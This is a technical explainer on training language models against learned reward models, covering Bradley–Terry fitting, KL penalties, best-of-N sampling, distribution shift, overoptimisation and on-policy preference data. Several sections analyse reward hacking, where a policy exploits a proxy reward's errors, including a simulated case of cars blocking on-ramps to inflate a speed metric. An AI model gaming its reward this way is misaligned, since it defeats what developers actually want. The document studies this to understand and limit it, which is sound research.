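# Reward model transfer and on-policy data in reinforcement learning from a learned reward

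## The procedure and its terms: training a policy against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks such as summarising a text or answering a chatbot user's question, where nobody can write down a rule for a good output but a reader can usually tell which of two is better. Developers first collect comparisons between outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives any output a single score. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries outputs and learns from their scores, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Other AI models, rather than people, now often supply the comparisons, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

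The *policy* is the system being trained. For a language model, it is the probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. The *true reward* is what the developers want from the policy, such as good summaries, and the reward model approximates it from a limited number of comparisons. Training changes the policy, and after a while its outputs no longer resemble the ones people compared. A reward model that looked accurate at the start can then give the new outputs wrong scores.

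### One pass through the loop

Summarisation is a convenient example because researchers have used it for years. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) still used Reddit summaries to compare a new training algorithm with an established one.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI started with pretrained language models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these on summaries that the posters had written, keeping only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left 123,169 posts. The fine-tuned model then served as the first version of the policy, the starting point for the reward model, and a fixed reference for measuring how far the policy had moved.

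For each post, the researchers then gathered summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the original poster and various baseline models. Paid labellers read two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one, and the team released 64,832 of them. The labels were noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73%, so the highest achievable accuracy on labels like these is well below 100%.

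After fitting the reward model to these pairs, the researchers trained the policy. The policy writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the finished summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A response sampled and scored for this purpose is called a *rollout*. The loop can then repeat, with labellers comparing summaries from the improved policy. Stiennon and colleagues followed this loop loosely, alternating between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything they had collected so far, and they changed the details as the project went on.

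Labellers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against the learned reward to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that was only fine-tuned. Some of the gain came from length, since the trained policies wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for their summaries over the posters' by about five percentage points.

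### Fitting the reward model

The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength and that the chance of item *i* beating item *j* is its share of their combined strength, pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is the exponential of a score *r*, the formula for two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt *x* becomes

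P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

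The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen summary one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen summary one point below. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to training.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding a different constant for each Reddit post would not change the predictions either, because labellers only compared summaries of the same post. A raw score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the posters' own summaries averaged zero, a convention that carries no information about quality.

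### What the policy maximises

Left to chase the score alone, the policy would wander wherever the reward model's scores happened to be high. The standard objective therefore charges it for distance from the starting model, here written π₀:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π₀. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over responses drawn from π, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. In practice the developers subtract β times the log ratio from each rollout's score, so a summary that is 20 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model loses about 3β. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing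 onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model learned from.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) use this solution as a starting point in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. With β = 1, a two-point advantage in score multiplies one response's odds over another by about 7.4. Converting these proportions into probabilities requires summing over every possible response, so developers approach the solution in small steps.

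Each step follows the *policy gradient*. Write R for the score after the KL charge. Because the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the whole objective is an average over the policy's own samples:

∇J = E[ ( R(x, y) − b(x) ) · ∇ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

The procedure samples some summaries, makes those that scored above the *baseline* *b* more probable, and makes those that scored below it less probable. The baseline is often the average score for that post. Subtracting it does not change the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to one and the average of ∇ log π is therefore zero.

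The formula needs samples from the policy as it is now, and a single update makes the existing samples slightly out of date. The remedy is an identity from statistics. For a wanted distribution *p* and the distribution *q* that actually supplied the samples,

E_p[ f(y) ] = E_q[ f(y) · p(y) / q(y) ],

provided that *q* gives some probability to everything *p* does. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the *importance weight*. A summary that the current policy would write twice as often as the older one counts double. The identity is exact on average, although the weights can vary so much that a particular batch gives a poor estimate.

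Three algorithms are common in the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict rewards and uses its predictions as a baseline. It also clips the importance weight, so that a sample stops affecting the policy update once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the extra network, and instead normalises each response's score using the mean and standard deviation of scores in a group of responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) also samples several responses per prompt, but it uses the average score of the other responses as the baseline for each one and has no importance weight.

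### Best-of-N sampling

There is a way to optimise against a reward model without training anything. Draw N responses from the policy, score them all, and keep the highest. Researchers like this *best-of-N sampling* because it is simple and because N works as a dial for how hard to optimise. The selected responses follow a new distribution, and its distance from the original obeys

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

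To derive the right-hand side, let *u* be the fraction of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. For an ordinary sample, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of N its density is N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log *u*. That average is −1/N, so the result is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

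Many papers state the formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, as an equality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it that way for N up to 60,000, where it gives about 10 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a prompt has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large N gets, selection can at most return the better answer every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

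For free-form text the error is usually smaller. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the single most likely response. Any one wording of a summary is very improbable, so at modest N the formula is nearly exact. At N = 60,000, the bound guarantees an error below a tenth of a nat only if δ is around one in a hundred billion or less. For one-word answers, or a policy that has become nearly deterministic, the formula can badly overstate the distance.

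### Two places where samples enter

The summarisation loop uses responses both as preference pairs, which train the reward model, and as rollouts, which update the policy. Either can be *on-policy*, meaning generated by the current policy, or *off-policy*, meaning generated by another model or an earlier version of the policy. Authors often write "on-policy data" without saying whether they mean preference pairs or rollouts. Lambert's book uses "on-policy" in both senses. It describes a stage of one training recipe, with about a million pairs, as "on-policy preference data", and elsewhere applies "on-policy" to systems that score rollouts before the policy has changed.

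The preference pairs and the rollouts can go stale separately. If the team fits a reward model once and then trains the summariser against it for weeks, sampling new summaries at every step, the rollouts stay fresh while the preference pairs get older with each update. If labellers have just compared summaries from the latest policy, but the training system is still working through rollouts it generated several updates ago, the pairs are fresh and the rollouts are stale. This happens often because, as Lambert describes, large training systems commonly generate responses on one set of chips while another set updates the weights. How often to refit the reward model is therefore a separate setting from how often to sample. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) varied the number of policy updates between fits.

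The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. Importance weighting can correct the gradient from stale rollouts on average, but it doesn't help when the reward model misscores new kinds of summary, because weighting a sample doesn't change its score. Even if the reward model scores every sample correctly, an update from stale rollouts can still estimate the gradient for an earlier policy instead of the current one.

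### Two kinds of variance

*Reward variance* is how widely the reward model's scores spread over one policy's responses to one prompt. Suppose four summaries of a post score 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. After subtracting the average, two of them have no effect on the policy and the other two have very little. If all four scored exactly 2.0, the policy would learn nothing from the post. On a single prompt, the policy gradient equals the covariance between the score and ∇ log π, so it shrinks as the spread of scores shrinks. Even an accurate reward model can give low reward variance, because accuracy on preference pairs depends on the order of the scores and not on the gaps between them. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but this also magnifies any noise in nearly equal scores.

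*Gradient variance* is the random scatter of the estimated update from one batch to the next. Adding 100 to every score in the example leaves the reward variance and the true gradient unchanged. Without a baseline, however, every sampled summary gets a large push upwards, and training becomes erratic because the pushes only cancel over a very large number of samples. Subtracting the average score removes this problem without changing the reward variance, and drawing more rollouts also reduces the scatter. A developer generally wants enough reward variance and as little gradient variance as possible, so whether "high variance" is good or bad depends on which one the writer means.

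### Where rewards are still learned

For some tasks, a program can now replace the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy receives a reward of 1 if its final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Lambert reports that this has become the main form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and that most set-ups in these domains use no learned reward. Learned rewards are still used where quality is a matter of judgement, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a reply. Many training procedures combine the two. DeepSeek's R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, was trained for a long stage on checkable problems, and finally on a mixture of such problems and general prompts scored by preference reward models. Leading developers no longer publish their full procedures,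 so the exact balance between the two kinds of reward in the newest models is not public.

An automatic check removes the need for preference pairs and the risk that they go stale, but training still requires rollouts. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per answer, which makes generation slow and gives developers a stronger reason to train on samples from a slightly older policy.

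### Standing in for the true reward

Studying any of this requires knowing the true reward, and asking people to judge every version of every policy would cost too much. Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, got round this with a simulation that most later experiments copy. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold reward model*, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised each policy against one of the smaller models, the *proxy*, and scored the results with the gold model. The policy never trains directly on the gold scores, much as a policy in real use never trains directly on people's opinions.

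The procedure has been scaled up as models have grown. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They also simulated imperfect labellers, who choose the response the gold model scores higher only with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so their choices between nearly tied responses are almost random. This is closer to how the Reddit labellers behaved, who disagreed with the researchers about a quarter of the time.

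A gold model is also a learned model and may make some of the same errors as its proxies. The simulation lets researchers plot both models' scores over a single training run. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Training past the gold score's peak is called *overoptimisation*.

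## Why a reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes

The gap between the proxy score and the gold score has three possible sources. First, there may be no setting of the reward model's weights that reproduces the true reward. Training the reward model then finds the best compromise for the responses in the preference pairs, and different responses would have led to a different compromise. Second, where labellers compared few or no responses, the labels don't determine the scores, which depend instead on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Third, training the policy selects for high scores, so it makes responses more likely whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. As a result, errors that cancel out across ordinary responses don't cancel out across the highest-scoring ones.

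The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject differently, into objective compression, optimisation amplification, and co-adaptation of policy and evaluator. Compression is close to the problem of wrong form. A single number has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and more, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. Amplification includes both missing data and selection, because strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the evaluator's training data barely covered. Separating missing data from selection is useful because selection causes errors even where data are plentiful. Co-adaptation requires the evaluator to change with the policy, so it doesn't occur while the reward model is frozen.

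### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a response is a single number *z* with true reward 2z − z². The reward rises until z = 1 and then falls, much as a summary improves with more detail until it becomes too long. The policy draws *z* from a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation 0.25, and training changes only *m*. For the reward model, developers use least squares to fit a straight line to the true rewards of responses from the policy.

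The slope of such a line is the covariance of the reward with *z*, divided by the variance of *z*. For a normal distribution with variance s², the covariance of z² with *z* is 2ms², so

slope = (2s² − 2ms²) / s² = 2 − 2m.

At m = 0 the best line is 2z − 0.06. Its typical error there is 0.09, which is small compared with the true rewards' standard deviation of 0.51. The line always gives the response with the larger *z* the higher score. The true rewards of two responses differ by (z₁ − z₂)(2 − z₁ − z₂), so this ranking is correct whenever their *z* values average less than 1. At m = 0 the line misranks fewer than one pair in 100 million.

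The table shows how this line, fitted once at m = 0, performs as training changes the policy. The mean scores omit the constant −0.06, which doesn't affect any comparison.

| Policy mean *m* | Slope of the best line at *m* | Pairs the old line ranks correctly | Mean score from the old line | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | almost 100% | 0 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 99.8% | 1 | 0.69 |
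| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.2% | 3 | 0.69 |
| 2 | −2 | almost 0% | 4 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −4 | almost 0% | 6 | −3.06 |

The score climbs at a steady rate, so it doesn't show where the true reward starts to fall. The old line overrates the average response by m², which is 1 at the best policy and 9 at m = 3. Ranking accuracy also doesn't track the quality of the policy. At m = 1.5 the line ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round, yet the policy is still much better than it was at the start. The wrong rankings affect where further training moves the policy.

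A linear reward model could still have led the policy to the best value of *m* if developers had refitted it as the policy changed. The mean true reward is 2m − m² − 0.06, and its derivative with respect to *m* is 2 − 2m, exactly the slope of the line fitted at *m*. Each refitted line would therefore give the right direction for the next update, and the policy would stop at m = 1, even though the true reward is not linear. The slopes do not match exactly in general, but the example shows how a reward model of the wrong form can still be useful near the data it was fitted to.

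Real reward models learn from preference pairs instead of true rewards. This changes the calculation, but a line fitted to Bradley–Terry labels would still slope upwards when *m* is below 1, lie flat when *m* is 1, and slope downwards when *m* is above 1.

### Why more data from the starting policy does not help

A million more samples at m = 0 would only confirm the slope of 2. Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama make the general argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let π¹ be the starting policy, πⁱ the policy after some updates, and L(θ; π) the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with weights θ on pairs of responses from policy π.

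1. Developers sample pairs from π¹ and fit the reward model to them. As the number of pairs grows, the loss of the fitted model approaches the loss of θ°, the weights that minimise L(θ; π¹).
2. After some updates the rollouts come from πⁱ, and the reward model has to score those. The best weights for that task are θ*, which minimise L(θ; πⁱ).
3. By the definition of a minimum, L(θ°; πⁱ) is at least as large as L(θ*; πⁱ). The two are equal when πⁱ = π¹, which normally holds only at the first update.
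4. More pairs from π¹ bring the fitted model closer to θ°, which is the wrong target. Statisticians call such an estimate *inconsistent*: its error does not vanish however much data it uses.
5. The policy gradient multiplies ∇ log π by the scores, so it generally becomes inconsistent too, and training may not reach the best policy even with unlimited pairs and unlimited rollouts.

In the worked example, θ° is the slope 2 and θ* is the slope 2 − 2m. The rollouts in this argument are always fresh, and only the preference pairs are out of date.

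The third step gives only "at least as large", but the conclusion needs "larger". Ackermann and colleagues get the strict inequality by assuming that the true human reward lies outside the set of functions the reward model can represent, which makes the model *misspecified*. Without misspecification, the argument fails. The loss on any pair is lowest, on average, when the predicted probability equals the true one. If some weights reproduce the true reward, and people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, those weights give the right probability for every pair, whichever policy wrote it. They therefore minimise the loss on both the old and the new data, and the best fit on the old data is also a best fit on the new.

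The argument has a second gap, because a lower loss does not guarantee a better policy. The weights θ* predict preferences best on average over the current policy's pairs, but they may not give the best policy gradient. In the example, the same weights do both because the distribution is normal. Ackermann and colleagues, who correct the reward model for the shift with importance weights, acknowledge that this correction does not ensure that training converges to an optimal policy.

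In one experiment that illustrates the problem, a policy picks points in a square. The true reward is a surface with many ripples, and the reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, far too small to represent them. The network ranks the points that the initial policy picks well. As the policy shifts, the network's accuracy drops quickly, and the true reward rises and then falls. The experiment confirms the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it operates in practice, because the researchers chose a network that could not fit the true reward.

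### When the reward model can represent the true reward

Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels stays the same. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied the case where the model can represent that rule. They proved that the ordinary fit to the old data, with no correction, then does as well on the new data as any method using the same labels can, up to a constant factor. The result holds for a wide class of models with a fixed number of parameters.

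The shift still has a price. For a straight line through the origin, in units where the old inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the error on the new data is proportional to

(a² + v) / n,

where *a* is the distance the mean has moved, *v* is the new variance and *n* is the number of labels. Moving the policy of the worked example from m = 0 to m = 1 is a shift of four standard deviations, so *a* is 4 and *v* is 1. If the true reward really were a line, developers would need about 17 times as many labels for the same accuracy at m = 1 as at m = 0. That is expensive, but more data from the starting policy would at least work. With misspecification it may not: Ge and colleagues also showed that there are cases in which the ordinary fit never converges to the best model for the new inputs, while an importance-weighted fit does.

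Much therefore depends on whether reward models are misspecified. Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models come close to satisfying their condition, because they can represent many functions. But even a large reward model can be misspecified, because it gives each response one score, and labellers with different tastes do not in general choose as if they shared a single score. The Reddit labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' work, for example, often disagreed. The statistical literature does not settle the matter either. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes a lack of systematic studies of models that are both misspecified and over-parameterised, meaning they have more parameters than the data can determine.

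With an over-parameterised model, the old data may also fail to determine every parameter. Ge and colleagues' theorem on ordinary fits rules this out by assumption. In the worked example, a quadratic meets the assumption because samples near z = 0 are enough to estimate its three coefficients. A large network, however, could match the true reward, 2z − z², up to z = 1.5 and then turn upwards. At m = 0 only about one sample in a billion lies above 1.5, so in practice no label would distinguish the network from the true reward. Making the reward model more flexible can therefore correct a wrong functional form but still leave scores undetermined where data are missing. Unlimited data would determine those scores in principle, because a language model gives every response some probability, but no real dataset is nearly large enough.

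*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models. Their accuracy was almost the same on data like their training data, but the models diverged on other data, especially if they came from different pretraining seeds (the random numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data). If the errors came only from the models having the wrong form, models of the same form would tend to make the same mistakes. Part of the error must therefore be arbitrary, but not all of it, because reward models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same responses.

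A reward's accuracy on new data also depends on how developers derive it from the preference pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with the implicit rewards of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the policy to the pairs directly. A response's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model. On data like the training data, the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets both lost accuracy, but the ordinary model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

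Lin and colleagues also tested shifts in responses and shifts in prompts separately, though the two usually occur together. In one test, they kept the prompts fixed and took new responses from a Llama model before and after preference training. In the other, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse than the ordinary one in both. A changing policy shifts only the responses, so poor results on a new kind of prompt are not evidence that the reward model has lost accuracy because the policy changed.

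### Selecting for overestimates

Choosing responses by their scores can favor overrated ones, even when the reward model's errors are random noise. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, and each score has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average error across all the responses is close to zero, but the top-scoring response is overrated by 3.2 on average. Best-of-N sampling selects the top-scoring response in one step, while reinforcement learning gradually shifts the policy toward high-scoring responses.

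If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the best of 1,000 scores averages 4.6, of which 2.3 is real quality and 2.3 is error. The selected response is much better than a typical one, but the reward model still overrates it. So a gap between score and true reward is not by itself a sign that training has gone wrong. With errors like these, choosing the best of more responses always raises the expected true reward. True reward declines only when the errors are worse, for example when they grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. The fitted line has such errors, because its overestimate grows as m² while its score grows only as 2m.

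In language models, selection and missing data reinforce each other. *Helping or Herding?* also found that a policy becomes highly tuned to the particular reward model that scores it, and that reward models with equal accuracy on the original data tend to disagree more about the policy's responses as training continues.

### Low training error and high regret

The *regret* of a policy is how far its true reward falls short of the best achievable. According to Ackermann and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with a large regret.

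A reward model can have a low average error on the starting policy's responses and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the starting policy gives one bad response with probability 1 in 10,000. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it 1. Every other response has a true reward of 0.9 and is scored correctly. The mean squared error is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 sampled responses would miss the bad one about nine times out of ten. Yet the policy that maximises the score gives the bad response every time, so its regret is 0.9.

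Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on how far this can go. They compare the objective under the learned reward with the same objective under the true reward, and prove that

gap ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error on the training distribution).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved from the distribution that supplied the reward model's data. Averaged over the current policy's responses, the ratio of each response's probability under the current policy to its probability under that distribution equals 1 + χ². The proof uses importance weights to rewrite the average error, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the weights from the errors.

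For the policy that always gives the bad response, 1 + χ² is 10,000, and its square root is 100. The root mean squared error is 0.01, so the limit, which is the product of the two, is 1. This equals the gap between the score of 1 and the true reward of 0, so no tighter limit that uses only χ² and the mean squared error can hold in general. The limit can also be very loose. For the straight line at m = 1, the square root of 1 + χ² is about 3,000 and the limit is about 260, while the actual gap is 1.

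A low enough training error does guarantee a low regret, but "low enough" depends on the rarest response. If the training distribution gives every response a probability of at least *p*, the first factor cannot exceed 1/√p, and applying the limit to both the best policy and the chosen one gives

regret ≤ 2 · √(mean squared error / p).

The error therefore has to be far smaller than *p*. This is feasible for a multiple-choice question but not for free-form text, where the probability of any particular wording is extremely small. Developers also could not check the condition because, as Tang and colleagues point out, preference labels do not normally reveal the squared error against the true reward.

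### What a penalty for distance changes

The KL penalty in the standard objective restricts how much more likely any response can become. With scores between 0 and 1, the exact solution raises no response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). The first factor in the limit is then at most e^(1/(2β)), which is 1.6 for β = 1 and about 150 for β = 0.1. The probability of the single bad response rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000 with β = 0.1, which is harmless, but to 69% with β = 0.01.

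The fitted line is also sensitive to the penalty weight β. The KL divergence between the moved policy and the starting one is 8m² nats, so the penalised objective is 2m − 8βm², which is largest at m = 1/(8β). With β = 1/8, the policy happens to stop at the true optimum, m = 1. With β = 1/16, it moves to m = 2, where it does no better than before training, and with any smaller β it does worse. Developers cannot tell from the penalty which case they are in, because the right β depends on the true reward.

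Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, asked when a penalty can guarantee an improvement. They start from what makes a proxy look reasonable, namely that it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Average speed is a sensible proxy for traffic flow when people drive normally. In a traffic simulator, however, maximising it led the computer-controlled cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast while the cars on the ramps stood still. Let ρ be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain over that policy in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

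true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ].

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is guaranteed to be better than the base policy. The theorem does not show that such a policy exists, and using it requires an estimate of ρ. For the fitted line, ρ is 0.985 and the guarantee holds until *m* is about 0.57, although the policy stays better than the base policy until *m* = 2. A developer who maximised the guaranteed gain would stop near *m* = 0.4 and get only 64% of the available improvement, even with an almost perfectly correlated proxy.

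The theorem suggests penalizing the square root of the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. A response that is now 1,000 times as likely contributes about 7 to the KL average but 1,000 to the χ² average, because χ² doesn't take the logarithm of that ratio. In a language-model experiment with a simulated true reward, the base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty gave 16.94. That difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, and the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which real developers cannot do. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for using some penalty than for choosing χ² over KL.

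What the penalty compares matters more in tasks with many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a simulated insulin controller with a proxy that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could choose nearly the same dose as the base policy at every step and still take patients' glucose far outside the healthy range, because small reductions added up. Training with a KL penalty on the choice of dose did not improve on the base policy. Training with penalties on the resulting distribution of patient states and doses did, and the results came close to those from training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they differ for agents that take many actions in a row.

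### How typical is the worst case?

Results about regret usually concern a policy that has fully maximised the learned reward. Real training stops earlier, and it starts from a policy that almost never produces most of the wrongly scored responses. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed the path that policy gradient takes in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. They proved that errors confined to sufficiently improbable responses barely change the policy over a limited training time, because a response's influence on the update is proportional to its current probability. But the probability below which this holds falls exponentially as training gets longer, so the result does not cover a run that continues indefinitely.

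Some errors even help training. Shang and colleagues simulated a case with one excellent response worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, training on the correct rewards concentrated the policy on it and then stalled for a long time. When the mediocre response was instead scored −1, a large error, the policy moved directly to the excellent one. Other errors can be harmless because they affect responses that score below the policy's average, which usually lose probability anyway.

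It is hard to tell in advance which reward model errors will do harm. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each, and devised an accuracy measure that ignores mistakes among low-scoring responses. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to errors on likely responses did not consistently improve the predictions, which suggests that mistakes about rare responses are not the main reason accuracy predicts the gain poorly.

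Experiments that track the true reward during training have had mixed results. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which rewarded medical answers for meeting a list of written criteria, the gold score peaked around step 240 and then fell while the proxy kept rising. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found no such divergence. Its reward was a judge model's estimated probability that an answer was correct. The researchers had an answer key for all 25,600 samples in each run but did not show it to the judge. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, even though the judge's calibration data contained none of this policy's answers.

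That is good evidence that a reward model can stay accurate while the policy changes, but the test was mild. A run of 100 steps would have ended well before the peak in *Rubric Dropout*, although steps in two different set-ups are not strictly comparable. Also, 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all right or all wrong, so they gave the policy almost nothing to learn from and put little pressure on the judge. The researchers could see the gap at every step because they had an answer key. Where quality is a matter of judgement there is no key, and developers have to collect new labels on the current policy's responses to find out whether the scores are still accurate.

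## Choosing the preference data: how much should come from the policy itself

Before reinforcement learning starts, developers choose which responses go into the preference pairs. They can sample both responses from the starting policy, take them from other models, download a public dataset, or combine these sources. The choice affects how well the reward model ranks the policy's responses and how far apart it scores them. The rollouts come from the policy in every case.

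### What each source costs and covers

Pairs sampled from the starting policy match the responses that the reward model will score at the first policy update, but they still need labels. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), labelling the preference data for Tülu 3, an open training recipe, cost about $10,000 with GPT-4o as the judge. That data covers about 271,000 prompts, so labelling cost roughly four cents per prompt. Labelling continuously during training costs more because it requires a judge inside the training loop. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, in which developers generate one batch from the policy before training and add it to existing data.

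Sampling from other models gives a wider range of responses, including some that the policy rarely writes now but may write later. It can also remove the need for a judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* paired each response from a 3-billion-parameter model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, and always labeled the larger model's response as better.

A public dataset is already labeled, but its responses come from whichever models its makers sampled. UltraFeedback, which several of the experiments below use, has about 60,000 prompts with responses from a pool of models. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many new teams therefore rely on AI labels or on a ready-made reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, took only the prompts from an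 older public dataset and used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model to score the policy's rollouts. A team that does this collects no preference pairs, but it inherits the choices of whoever trained the reward model.

### Varying the share of on-policy pairs

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of the preference pairs changes a reward model. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They set aside 33,135 UltraFeedback prompts for training reward models and 8,284 for reinforcement learning. They then trained five reward models, taking both responses in each pair from the starting policy for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the prompts and from UltraFeedback for the rest. A gold reward model labelled every pair, so the five training sets differed only in where the responses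 came from.

For comparison, the researchers also trained policies on the gold reward and on a flattened copy, made by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the reinforcement learning prompts. The flattened reward still ranks every pair correctly, but it gives all responses to those prompts nearly the same score.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Place by gain in true reward after one epoch |
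|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | not ranked |

On-policy pairs doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's own responses from 58.7% to 66%, nearly doubling the margin over the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses fell, and most of the drop came from raising the share of on-policy pairs from 75% to 100%. That change lowered it by 10 points and raised accuracy on the policy's responses by only 0.4 points.

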